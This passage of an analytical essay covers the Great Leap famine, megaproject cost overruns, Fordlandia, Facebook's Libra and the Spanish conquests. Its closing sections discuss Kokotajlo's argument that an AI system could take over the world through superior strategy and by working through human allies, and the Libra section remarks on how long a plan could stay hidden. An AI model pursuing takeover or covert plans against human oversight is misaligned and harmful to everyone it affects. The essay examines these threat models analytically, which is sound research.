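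Senior officials knew that these reports were exaggerated and tried to correct for it. In November the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, marked down the local figures and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The real harvest was about 200 million. The reports were hard to correct because provinces had exaggerated by very different amounts, from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong. Halving every report would have put Shandong's harvest at about twice its true size and Jilin's at little more than half.

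The leaders began to worry about having too much grain, so Mao proposed sowing less of it, and the area under grain fell by about a tenth in 1959. The harvest fell by 15 percent that year and 16 percent the next, to roughly 143 million tons. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, blame planners who expected too much from collective farming, moved resources into industry and took so much grain from peasants that they became too weak to work well.

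The state bought grain from the communes at prices it set, and the communes could not refuse to sell. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the state's share of the harvest rose from 15 percent in 1957 to 24 percent in 1959. Most of this grain fed the cities, but China also exported a net 4.16 million tons in 1959, enough to feed about 22 million people for a year. Net exports that year were the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, and were partly meant to pay for machinery.

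### Why the correction came late

At a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap and the false reports. Mao purged him, and local officials went on reporting large harvests. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned of this only in October 1960.

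Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and saw how bad things were. The government then cut its grain purchases, sent workers back to the farms and imported 5.8 million tons of grain. Once it tried, it was able to stop most of the dying. Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961.

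Estimates of the total death toll range from 16.5 million (demographer Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (historian Frank Dikötter, 2010). Judith Banister estimated 30 million in 1987. The estimates differ so much because many deaths went unregistered and researchers disagree about how many people would have died anyway.

### Why more people died where more food grew

Meng and colleagues calculated that the state's purchases in 1959 left an average of about 2,330 calories a day for each person in the countryside. They put the average needed for survival, counting children and the elderly, at about 800. If these figures are roughly right, the countryside as a whole had enough food, and people starved because some places had far too little.

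Provinces that grew more grain per head had more deaths in the famine, the opposite of what one would expect. Meng and colleagues compared deaths with grain production across provinces from 1953 to 1982. They estimated each province's production from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, because officials had falsified the harvest figures. In normal years, deaths were unrelated to grain production per head. In the famine years, 10 percent more grain per head went with about 1.4 percent more deaths. The same pattern appeared in 511 counties, where they used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years.

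They argue that the government decided in advance how much food to buy from each region, based on past harvests, and did not adjust the amounts when the harvest failed. In their example, an imaginary country has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food to survive. The government expects one year in five to be bad and sets its purchases so that each of the three gets about 134 tons on average.

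| Tons of food | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year (20% lower) | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed purchase or delivery | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the fertile region starves, even though it grows the most food. Its harvest falls by 50 tons and the poorer region's by only 34, but the state still takes as much from each as before. The country still has 336 tons, so the government could give everyone 112 if it were able to adjust its purchases after the harvest.

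Meng and colleagues then estimated how far each province's real harvest fell short of what the government probably expected. Deaths rose with the size of this shortfall. By their rough calculation, it accounts for 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. Local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages. Meng and colleagues suggest that a government might want fixed purchases because local leaders gain less from lying if the state takes the same amount whatever they report.

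Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was inflexible by design. After floods in 1954, the government cut its grain purchases in Hubei province from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent grain there. It also generally bought less from provinces with worse harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. This suggests that the government could adjust when it knew about a bad harvest, and that false reports kept it from knowing. The two explanations are compatible, since purchases based on old figures do more harm when nobody reports that the figures are wrong.

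### Promotion and grain purchases

Some provincial leaders took much more grain than others. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attribute part of the difference to the leaders' chances of promotion. The party's Central Committee had full members and lower-ranking alternate members. The Politburo, a body of about 20 people, ranked above both. Most of its members under Mao were veterans of the party's early struggles, and newcomers rarely got in (Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). A full member therefore had little left to gain by pleasing Mao, but an alternate could hope for full membership, which brought far more status and privilege.

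Provinces governed by alternates had excess purchases about 3 percent higher than those governed by full members, and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. In a province of 30 million, that is about 33,000 more deaths. Political rank alone explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate. This share may overlap with the share Meng and colleagues attribute to fixed purchases, so adding the two could count some deaths twice.

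Alternates might have governed different kinds of provinces from full members, which would distort the comparison. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) therefore compares officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The gap in purchases between these two groups was three times the average gap between all full members and all alternates, as one would expect if the officials closest to promotion tried hardest to earn it.

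### What the leaders knew

False reporting by subordinates is a common form of friction. A superior who rewards good news gets more of it, whether or not it is true. In some economic models, such exaggeration does little lasting harm to decisions because a rational superior expects it and corrects for it. Tan corrected for it, but by far too little. Even an accurate correction to the national total would not have shown him which provinces were starving.

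Fan and colleagues examined how each level of government used the grain it controlled, for evidence of what it knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 they were selling more back where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not begin taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The provincial officials evidently knew about the famine and kept it from Beijing.

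But Beijing may have known about the famine and still failed to act. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter argues that Mao received many reports of the horror and still demanded more grain, ordering the party at a March 1959 meeting to take up to a third of the grain. Dikötter quotes him as saying at that meeting that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians read this remark as a metaphor for cancelling industrial projects. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from state archives that the Leap's failure was soon obvious and that officials deliberately ignored it.

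Mao probably did not know the full scale of the famine in 1959, but he had enough warnings to justify checking, and he punished the most senior official who warned him. Better technology would have solved only part of this problem. Satellite images could now quickly disprove a claimed yield of 453 tons per hectare, but a government or an AI system using them would still have to change its plans when they showed poor results.

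### Scott's four conditions

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, offers a general explanation of such disasters. Its central idea is legibility, which states create by simplifying society so that they can measure and manage it. Early states knew little about who their subjects were or what they owned, so they introduced surnames, standard weights and land registers. Scott compares this to the modern beehive, whose removable frames let a beekeeper inspect the colony and take honey without destroying it.

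Scott argues that the worst state schemes combine four conditions. Legibility gives the state the capacity to reorganise society. High modernism, an ideology of extreme confidence in scientific planning, makes its leaders want to do so. An authoritarian government is willing to use force, and the population is too weak to resist. Planners then override practical knowledge gained by experience, which Scott calls *mētis*. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complains that this is largely Hayek's argument about local knowledge and that Scott gives Hayek too little credit.

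In Tanzania, President Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million rural people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere wanted to give them schools, clean water and tractors, which was hard while they lived scattered across the countryside. But many of the new villages were on poor soil or too far from the fields for farmers to guard their crops, and crowding spread cholera and livestock diseases. Scott thinks a stronger state would have done more damage. Many Tanzanian peasants ran away, smuggled goods or worked as slowly as they dared, which Chinese peasants had much less chance to do.

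China in 1958 met all four conditions, but the Leap also shows that a state can control people without knowing what they produce. The communes made peasants easier to count and command. But the government had abolished grain markets, so it lost the rising prices that would have revealed a shortage and was left with figures from officials who feared for their careers. Like the American hamlet scores in Vietnam, these figures looked orderly but were a poor guide to what was happening.

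The main criticism of Scott is that he blames planning for harm done by dictatorship. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his four conditions to saying that the worst wildfires need dry brush, drought, wind and a committed arsonist. Democracies also hold censuses and draw maps, and this usually doesn't lead to deaths. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) interprets Scott as mainly an opponent of authoritarian rule. If that is right, the dispute is mostly about emphasis.

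### The same state's health campaigns

Dictatorship alone cannot explain the famine either, because the same government was very good at keeping people alive. Life expectancy in China rose from between 35 and 40 years in 1949 to about 65 by 1980. The government vaccinated hundreds of millions of people, trained midwives, cleaned up water supplies and organised peasants to destroy the snails that spread schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Like the Great Leap, these campaigns relied on national targets, mass mobilisation and pressure from above. They even limited the famine's death toll. Meng and colleagues note that, partly because of earlier public health work, few victims died of infectious disease, usually a major cause of death in famines.

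One difference is that the health workers' methods had already worked elsewhere. A smallpox vaccine works as well in Sichuan as in Shandong, so the people giving it need little local knowledge, whereas the best ploughing depth depends on the soil. Health campaigns also went wrong when they relied on a bad theory. In 1958 the government had people kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. But sparrows also eat insects that damage crops, and the government called off the killing in 1960.

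False reports also did less damage in health than in agriculture. If an official claimed to have vaccinated 1,000 children but had vaccinated only 600, those 600 still benefited. If an official reported twice the actual harvest, the state might take grain that the village needed to survive. Most parents also wanted their children to live, so health workers and villagers usually had the same goal, whereas the state and the peasants were competing for the same grain.

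The state managed to seize the grain, which required little from the peasants beyond not stopping it, but failed to raise the harvest, which depended on their skill, effort and strength.

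## Corporate megaprojects: cost overruns, Fordlandia and Libra

A company usually has to hire workers, buy materials, attract customers and get permission from governments, whereas the Chinese state could simply seize grain. Large companies do these things every day, but most big projects still cost more than planned, finish late or deliver less than their backers promised. A few fail completely even though the company behind them had plenty of money and skilled staff. Henry Ford's rubber plantation in the Amazon and Facebook's digital currency, Libra, failed in this way, for very different reasons.

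### How often big projects go to plan

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues have built the largest database of such projects. It covers corporate and government projects, including railways, dams, power stations, computer systems and Olympic Games. About 47.9 percent finished on budget or better, 8.5 percent finished both on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published these figures in their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, and Budzier gives the same figures for 16,357 projects in *Infrastructure Project Procurement, Management, and Cost Containment*.

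This is a poor record of prediction, since 12.5 percent of projects would pass all three tests if the tests were independent and each project had an even chance of passing each one. But the 0.5 percent figure understates how often projects succeed in the ordinary sense. A railway that opens a month late, slightly over budget and with 98 percent of the expected passengers fails all three tests. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years late, and cost about 14 times its original budget, yet few people now consider it a failure.

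Shortfalls in benefits are a better guide to whether organisations got what they wanted. Budzier puts the average shortfall at 5 percent for roads, 11 percent for dams, 23 percent for railways and 28 percent for IT projects. Most of these organisations seem to have got most of what they wanted, but paid more than they expected.

The results differ greatly between types of project, as Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, show with data from 2023.

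| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | On budget or below | Overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
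| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |

IT projects make up almost half of the full list, and excluding them lowers the share of projects on budget from 48 percent to about 39 percent.

Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects* links the good record of wind and solar power to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, and the crew installing them repeats a few simple tasks. If the first row goes badly, the crew can fix it cheaply and do better on the second. A nuclear power station is closer to a single enormous object, which engineers cannot fully test until they have nearly finished it. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports similar results from a separate collection of 401 electricity projects.

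Olympic hosts have unusual difficulty controlling costs. The opening date is fixed, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) negotiates the events with sports federations. Neither the IOC nor the federations pay for overruns. When something goes wrong, the host cannot delay the Games or drop part of them, so it spends more. Most host cities are also hosting the Games for the first time.

### Why the average overrun can mislead

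Most IT projects in the table finished on budget, yet their average overrun was 73 percent because a small share of projects had enormous overruns. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes the 2023 book as finding that 18 percent of IT projects run more than 50 percent over budget, and that these overrun by 447 percent on average. They alone add about 80 percentage points to the overall average (0.18 × 447). For that average to be only 73 percent, the other 82 percent of projects must finish about 9 percent under budget on average.

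Suppose a company plans ten IT projects at $1 million each, and a manager relies on the average overrun to budget $1.73 million for each one. In a typical case, about eight would cost around $910,000 each and the other two about $5.5 million each. The total budget would be roughly right, but hardly any project would cost close to $1.73 million. There is a 14 percent chance (0.82<sup>10</sup>) that none of the ten would have a large overrun, in which case the company might wrongly conclude that it had mastered IT projects.

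Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 4,677 IT projects. The median project came in exactly on budget, but the average overrun was 80 percent. The worst overrun was on a customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. That job alone accounts for about 6 of the 80 percentage points.

They found that overruns follow a power law among projects that cost more than twice their budget. About 40 percent of the projects that exceed four times their budget also exceed eight times, and the same proportion holds for each further doubling. With a bell-shaped distribution, the numbers would fall towards zero much faster. They suggest that large overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one faulty component can force changes in many others. A computer simulation of this process produced similar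 overruns, but that does not show that real ones happen this way.

A later comparison, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), found that IT costs have a fatter tail than those of any of 22 other project types. In the best-fitting distribution, at least half of the projects that exceed any given cost also exceed twice that cost. Each doubling therefore adds at least as much to the average as the one before, so the average has no upper limit. Real costs are limited because companies run out of money or cancel projects, but the average of past projects may still be a poor guide to how bad the next disaster will be.

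### Optimism, lying and forecasts from past projects

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns mainly to optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Optimism bias is the tendency to expect one's own plans to go better than similar plans usually do. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* traces it to the "inside view", in which planners estimate from the details of their own project and pay little attention to how other projects turned out. Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. For example, Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite research showing that the IOC pressed the organisers of the Tokyo Games to publish budgets below experts' forecasts.

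Budzier reports that when 240 project leaders chose the bias that had most affected their project, 25 percent picked overconfidence or optimism and 14 percent picked political self-interest. People are probably more willing to admit to overconfidence or optimism than to political self-interest.

A better forecaster could correct an optimistic estimate, but that does not help much if the people who supply the estimate already know it is too low. Such strategic misrepresentation is another principal-agent problem, like Soviet managers hiding spare capacity, except that project planners overstate what they can deliver rather than understate it.

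Flyvbjerg's remedy for both is reference class forecasting, which uses a base rate instead of the details of the plan. A forecaster collects data on finished projects of the same kind, works out how often they overran and by how much, and adjusts the new estimate to match. According to a presentation in the National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, this allows even for problems nobody has thought of, because the final costs of past projects include whatever went wrong.

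Half of past Olympic Games overran their budgets by more than 118 percent, and a fifth by more than 273 percent. A city that bids $4 billion would therefore need to budget about $8.7 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or about $14.9 billion for an 80 percent chance. Hosts typically add only 10 to 15 percent, which would give at most $4.6 billion.

Several countries have adopted this approach for transport projects, according to the International Transport Forum (2015), and one study found that overruns in the United Kingdom fell afterwards. But a promoter who knows that officials will add 40 percent to every estimate can submit an even lower one.

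### Disputes over the data

In 2018, two construction management researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, published an attack on Flyvbjerg's early work on transport projects. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes them as calling the findings "akin to fake news". They objected that the sample was unrepresentative, that it was unclear which estimate he had compared final costs with, and that there was no evidence that delusion and deception were the main causes of overruns.

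Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that they had always acknowledged the sample was unrepresentative. They argued that the true record was probably worse, because organisations with bad results have more reason to keep their data private. They used the budget at the time of the decision to build as their baseline because they wanted to know whether decision makers had been well informed. In their data, 86 percent of transport projects went over budget, as did 55 of 58 Australian projects in an earlier study by Love himself.

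This is good evidence on whether overruns are common, but less convincing on why they happen. Outsiders cannot check all of the data because many of the organisations that supplied it insisted on confidentiality.

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, gives a reason to doubt that overruns prove the estimates were biased. Suppose a government is considering many roads, each of which would really cost $100 million. Honest engineers estimate a third of them at $80 million, a third at $100 million and a third at $120 million, so their estimates are right on average. If the government builds only the roads with the lowest estimates, every one will overrun by 25 percent, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

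Eliasson also followed 292 Swedish road and rail investments from their first appearance in a national plan. Estimated costs rose by 28 percent on average as projects moved from early to late planning, but by only about 7 percent between the final go-ahead and completion. By the final go-ahead it was usually too late to reconsider, because the government rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan. This evidence suggests that the builders carried out detailed plans fairly well, and that the larger errors came from committing to projects before anyone knew much about them.

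In *Bias versus error*, Ika, Pinto and colleagues (2023) conclude from two over-budget buildings, a hospital in Colorado and a concert hall in Paris, that honest mistakes and bias combine to cause cost overruns. This seems the most likely explanation in general, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the overruns is due to lying.

### Ford's rubber plantation in the Amazon

In the 1920s the Ford Motor Company owned mines, forests and a railway, but it still had to buy rubber for its tyres. Most rubber came from British and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia, and in 1922 Britain restricted exports to raise the price. In 1927 Ford obtained a concession of about 10,000 square kilometres, a third the size of Belgium, on the Tapajós River in the Brazilian Amazon. The company began work in 1928, clearing forest and building a town called Fordlandia for a planned population of 10,000. The town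 had a hospital, schools, a power plant and a sawmill.

Ford was one of the richest people in the world, and his company sold about 1.5 million cars in the United States in 1929. But its managers in Brazil knew very little about tropical farming. The company's land there was hilly and infertile, and ocean-going ships could not reach it when the river was low. The managers planted rubber trees close together, as growers did in Asia.

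Wild rubber trees in the Amazon stand far apart, which limits the spread of South American leaf blight, a fungus that kills young leaves. In a plantation, the fungus spreads easily once the trees' crowns grow close together, and repeated attacks weaken or kill the trees. Asian plantations were free of the fungus because the seeds that the British explorer Henry Wickham took from the Tapajós region in 1876 had not carried it to Asia.

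The company also had trouble with its workers. It paid well by local standards but banned alcohol, made them work through the midday heat and served them American food. Many left after earning some cash, since they could live by farming and fishing. In December 1930 managers replaced waiters in the dining hall with a self-service queue. An argument over the change turned into a riot in which workers smashed time clocks, trucks and machinery. The managers fled, and order returned only after Brazilian soldiers arrived. The company later gave in to the workers on food.

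In the early 1930s Ford finally hired an expert on rubber diseases, James Weir. On his advice, the company swapped part of its land for a flatter site downriver at Belterra in 1934 and brought in high-yielding trees from Asia. Leaf blight and insects attacked these trees too. In 1942 the two plantations produced about 750 tons of rubber, roughly a thousandth of what American industry had used the year before. Ford's grandson sold the plantations to the Brazilian government in 1945 for about $244,000, after the company had spent about $20 million.

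An expert would have avoided many of these mistakes at the start. A survey would have ruled out the first site, and Asian growers already had better trees. Leaf blight had ruined plantations in Suriname and British Guiana by the early 1920s, so a plant pathologist could have warned Ford before he bought the land. The managers could have prevented the riot without any expertise in botany by asking the workers what they wanted to eat and when they preferred to work.

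But nobody in 1928 knew how to grow rubber profitably in dense stands in the Amazon. Ford's staff tried grafting the tops of blight-resistant trees onto trunks that produced plenty of latex. Testing a combination took years, because a rubber tree needs at least five years before it can be tapped and the blight gets much worse as the trees' crowns grow together. A cleverer botanist could have run better trials, and several at once, but the trees would not have grown any faster. Most later attempts to establish large rubber plantations in the Amazon have also failed.

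The tyre maker Harvey Firestone had the same aim and largely avoided the problem. He sent experts to Liberia in December 1923, before committing himself, and his company started a plantation there in 1926. West Africa had suitable land and no leaf blight. Unlike Ford, Firestone also got labour through local chiefs, who often forced people to work. His plantation became one of the largest in the world and still produces rubber. The comparison suggests that Ford's worst mistake was his choice of location, which good advice could have corrected.

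### Facebook's Libra currency

Lack of expertise was much less of a problem for Facebook's planned currency. Facebook announced Libra on 18 June 2019, when the company had about 2.4 billion monthly users and almost $50 billion in cash and securities. David Marcus, a former president of the payments company PayPal, led the project. An association based in Geneva was to run the currency, and its 28 founding members included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber and Spotify.

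People would have been able to send Libra as easily as a text message. The association planned to keep the currency's value stable by holding a reserve of bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies, including dollars and euros. It intended to launch Libra in the first half of 2020.

Governments objected immediately. On the day of the announcement, French finance minister Bruno Le Maire said that Libra must not become a sovereign currency. The same day, Maxine Waters, chair of the US House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to halt development. On 10 July, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell told Congress that Libra raised serious concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. A week later, Marcus had to defend the plan before Senate and House committees.

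The officials worried that a currency used by a large share of Facebook's customers could weaken a central bank's control over money, especially in small countries, and that a rush to cash it in could disrupt financial markets. Many also distrusted Facebook, which was about to pay a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' data.

Governments did not need a new law to stop Libra, because they already had authority over the companies it relied on. On 8 October two US senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe, warning that joining Libra would bring closer scrutiny of all the companies' payment business. PayPal had withdrawn a few days earlier, and the three companies left on 11 October, together with eBay and Mercado Pago. For Visa, Libra was a small bet on a new market and did not justify endangering its main business.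 When the association signed its charter on 14 October, 21 of the 28 founding members remained.

Facebook then promised not to launch Libra anywhere until American regulators approved it. In April 2020 the association shifted its focus to separate digital versions of existing currencies, such as the dollar and the euro, which threatened central banks less. It renamed the project Diem in December 2020 and moved its main operations to the United States in 2021, where it planned to issue a digital dollar through Silvergate, a small Californian bank. The regulators still did not approve it, and in January 2022 Silvergate bought Diem's technology for about $182 million.

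Marcus said in 2024 that the project had met every legal and regulatory requirement and that the US government killed it for political reasons. According to him, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Powell in 2021 that letting it go ahead would be political suicide. Marcus was defending his own project, but when Diem closed, its chief executive, Stuart Levey, also said that talks with federal regulators had made clear the project could not proceed.

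### Would a quieter launch have worked?

Other digital currencies grew while Facebook was waiting for permission. Tether, a token worth one dollar that first appeared in 2014, grew from about $3.5 billion in circulation in June 2019 to $78 billion in January 2022. USD Coin, from the American companies Circle and Coinbase, grew from less than half a billion dollars to about $50 billion. Both started out serving mainly cryptocurrency traders, a market that few politicians cared about. By the time Congress passed a law on such tokens in 2025, they had millions of users and an industry that lobbied for them, and Libra's deputy chairman, Dante Disparte, had moved to Circle. The law regulated the tokens instead of banning them.

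M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, had a similar start in Kenya. The phone company Safaricom launched it in 2007 after talking to the central bank, which let it go ahead. About 5 million people had signed up by late 2008, when the finance ministry ordered an audit, reportedly after banks complained. The audit found no serious problems, and shutting the service down by then would have angered a large share of Kenyan voters.

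Facebook also met resistance when it tried something like the approach these cases suggest would have worked better, which was to begin with a small service in existing currencies and expand it gradually. In October 2021 it tested a digital wallet in the United States and Guatemala, using a digital dollar from another firm, Paxos. Five senators told it to stop that same day. In Brazil, the central bank suspended payments through Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp about a week after their launch in June 2020, though it allowed them the following year. Officials were by then watching Facebook closely, partly because of Libra, but a company with 2.4 billion users could hardly have seemed small to them even without the Libra announcement.

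Tether and USD Coin are also survivors, so looking only at them makes a quiet start seem safer than it is. The digital currency e-gold opened in 1996 and attracted millions of accounts with little attention from the authorities. In 2007 American prosecutors charged its owners with money laundering and running an unlicensed business. The owners pleaded guilty the next year, and the currency collapsed.

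A low profile gave Tether and M-Pesa time to gain users who would have objected if a government had shut them down. They could not stay hidden, because a currency is useful only if many people know about it and accept it. Someone whose plan does not depend on public adoption could keep it secret for longer, so Libra's fate is weak evidence of how soon anyone would notice such a plan.

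## Small forces that did take over: conquistadors, the East India Company and coups

Small groups have sometimes taken control of societies that were many times their size and began with far more resources. In the sixteenth century two Spanish expeditions, each starting with a few hundred soldiers, brought down the largest empires in the Americas. By 1803 a London trading company controlled much of India. Roughly half of the coups attempted since 1950 have succeeded, although most of a country's soldiers usually take no part.

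### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay about three conquistadors for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in Peru, both for Spain, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined.

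All three men began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' soldiers and wealth, and had much to learn about the places they were invading. They also had enemies on their own side. Their technology was better, but their opponents could still kill a man in steel armour. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did.

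He concludes that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. The people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders. An AI system might therefore need only a similar advantage in strategy and diplomacy to take over, and it could work through people who followed its advice.

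Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail and was guessing about the role of cunning. He also wrote that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

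The Aztec empire had several million people, who paid tribute to the island city of Tenochtitlan. Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In September he reached Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first and then allied with him. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat to.

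The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan in November. By their own account, they took him hostage and ruled through him for months. In the spring of 1520 a larger Spanish force landed with orders to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and the Spaniards fled at night, losing hundreds of men.

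The invasion would probably have ended there if Tlaxcala had not taken in the survivors. Over the following months other cities joined them, some out of hatred for the Aztecs and some because they thought the Aztecs would lose. In May 1521 Cortés began the final siege of Tenochtitlan, which fell in August. He had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of the attacking army.

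### Peru from 1532

Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The empire had perhaps 10 million people, but it had just been through a civil war between the half-brothers Atahualpa and Huáscar. Atahualpa had won and was camped with a large army near the town of Cajamarca.

On 16 November Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro in the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings on horseback, killed at least 2,000 people and captured the emperor. No Spaniard died. The army outside the town did not attack, probably because its commanders feared for Atahualpa's life and had no orders.

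Inca officials were used to obeying the emperor, and they kept obeying Atahualpa in captivity. He had them collect a huge ransom in gold and silver, and he had Huáscar killed, which removed the other possible leader of a resistance. Pizarro executed Atahualpa in July 1533 and marched on the capital, Cuzco. Huáscar's supporters and peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari, joined him on the way. By November he had up to 300 Spaniards and perhaps 40,000 allies, and they took the city.

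Pizarro then made Manco, another of the royal brothers, a puppet emperor. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for ten months. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and beat off an attack by 100 Spaniards and about 30,000 allies. The Incas were adapting by then, capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But Manco could not retake Cuzco, and his followers gradually gave up. The Spaniards had captured the emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon, but the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572, 40 years later.

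### What allies and disease explain

Historians have long objected to the story of a few brave Spaniards defeating whole empires. Matthew Restall, the best-known critic, showed in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that native and African fighters greatly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that many native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were secondary. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) argued that Restall sometimes attacked straw men, because few readers still believed the old myths. Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) reviews eight histories and finds that most now give native allies a central role.

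Restall went further in his 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, which Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra reviewed under the same title. In Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned a massacre along it to punish a city that had deserted them. He also argues that Moctezuma was never a prisoner and kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities. That last claim is speculative because Moctezuma left no record of his motives.

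Restall's stronger argument is that Cortés achieved little before Mexico and then led incompetent expeditions to Honduras and California. If unusual cunning explained his victory, we would expect him to have done better later, when he had more experience.

Kokotajlo had already called local allies crucial, so these corrections leave much of his argument intact. They also support the idea that a small force can win by joining somebody else's war. But they make it less clear that the Spaniards outwitted anyone, because the Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy Tenochtitlan and used the Spaniards to do it.

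Carballo explains that the allies did not expect the direct rule that Spain imposed, because empires in the region usually collected taxes and left local government alone. Tlaxcala did negotiate some autonomy, which lasted for the rest of the century. The Tlaxcalans also had no way of knowing how many settlers and soldiers Spain could keep sending across the Atlantic.

Disease probably mattered more in Peru than in the fall of Tenochtitlan. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had won over Tlaxcala and entered the capital. It killed Moctezuma's successor and many defenders, but also many of Cortés's allies. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

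In both countries, epidemics over the following century killed most of the native population and made it much harder to drive the Spaniards out. The epidemics are therefore a better explanation for why Spanish rule lasted than for the first victories.

### Albuquerque and the expeditions that failed

Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers at a time. Disease did not help him, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He too had local help, including ships and men from Timoji, a Hindu privateer, at Goa. But his aim was much smaller than Pizarro's. With a fleet, he could choose where to attack, and he could hold a fortified port without making the millions of people who lived inland obey him.

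Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean's trade by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. Portugal never closed the Red Sea for long, and by mid-century merchants were again shipping large amounts of spices through it.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts for each success. He predicted that there would be other stories like those of Cortés and Pizarro, looked for one, and found Albuquerque's. This was a fair test of whether more successes existed, but it could not show how many expeditions had failed, and a good many had.

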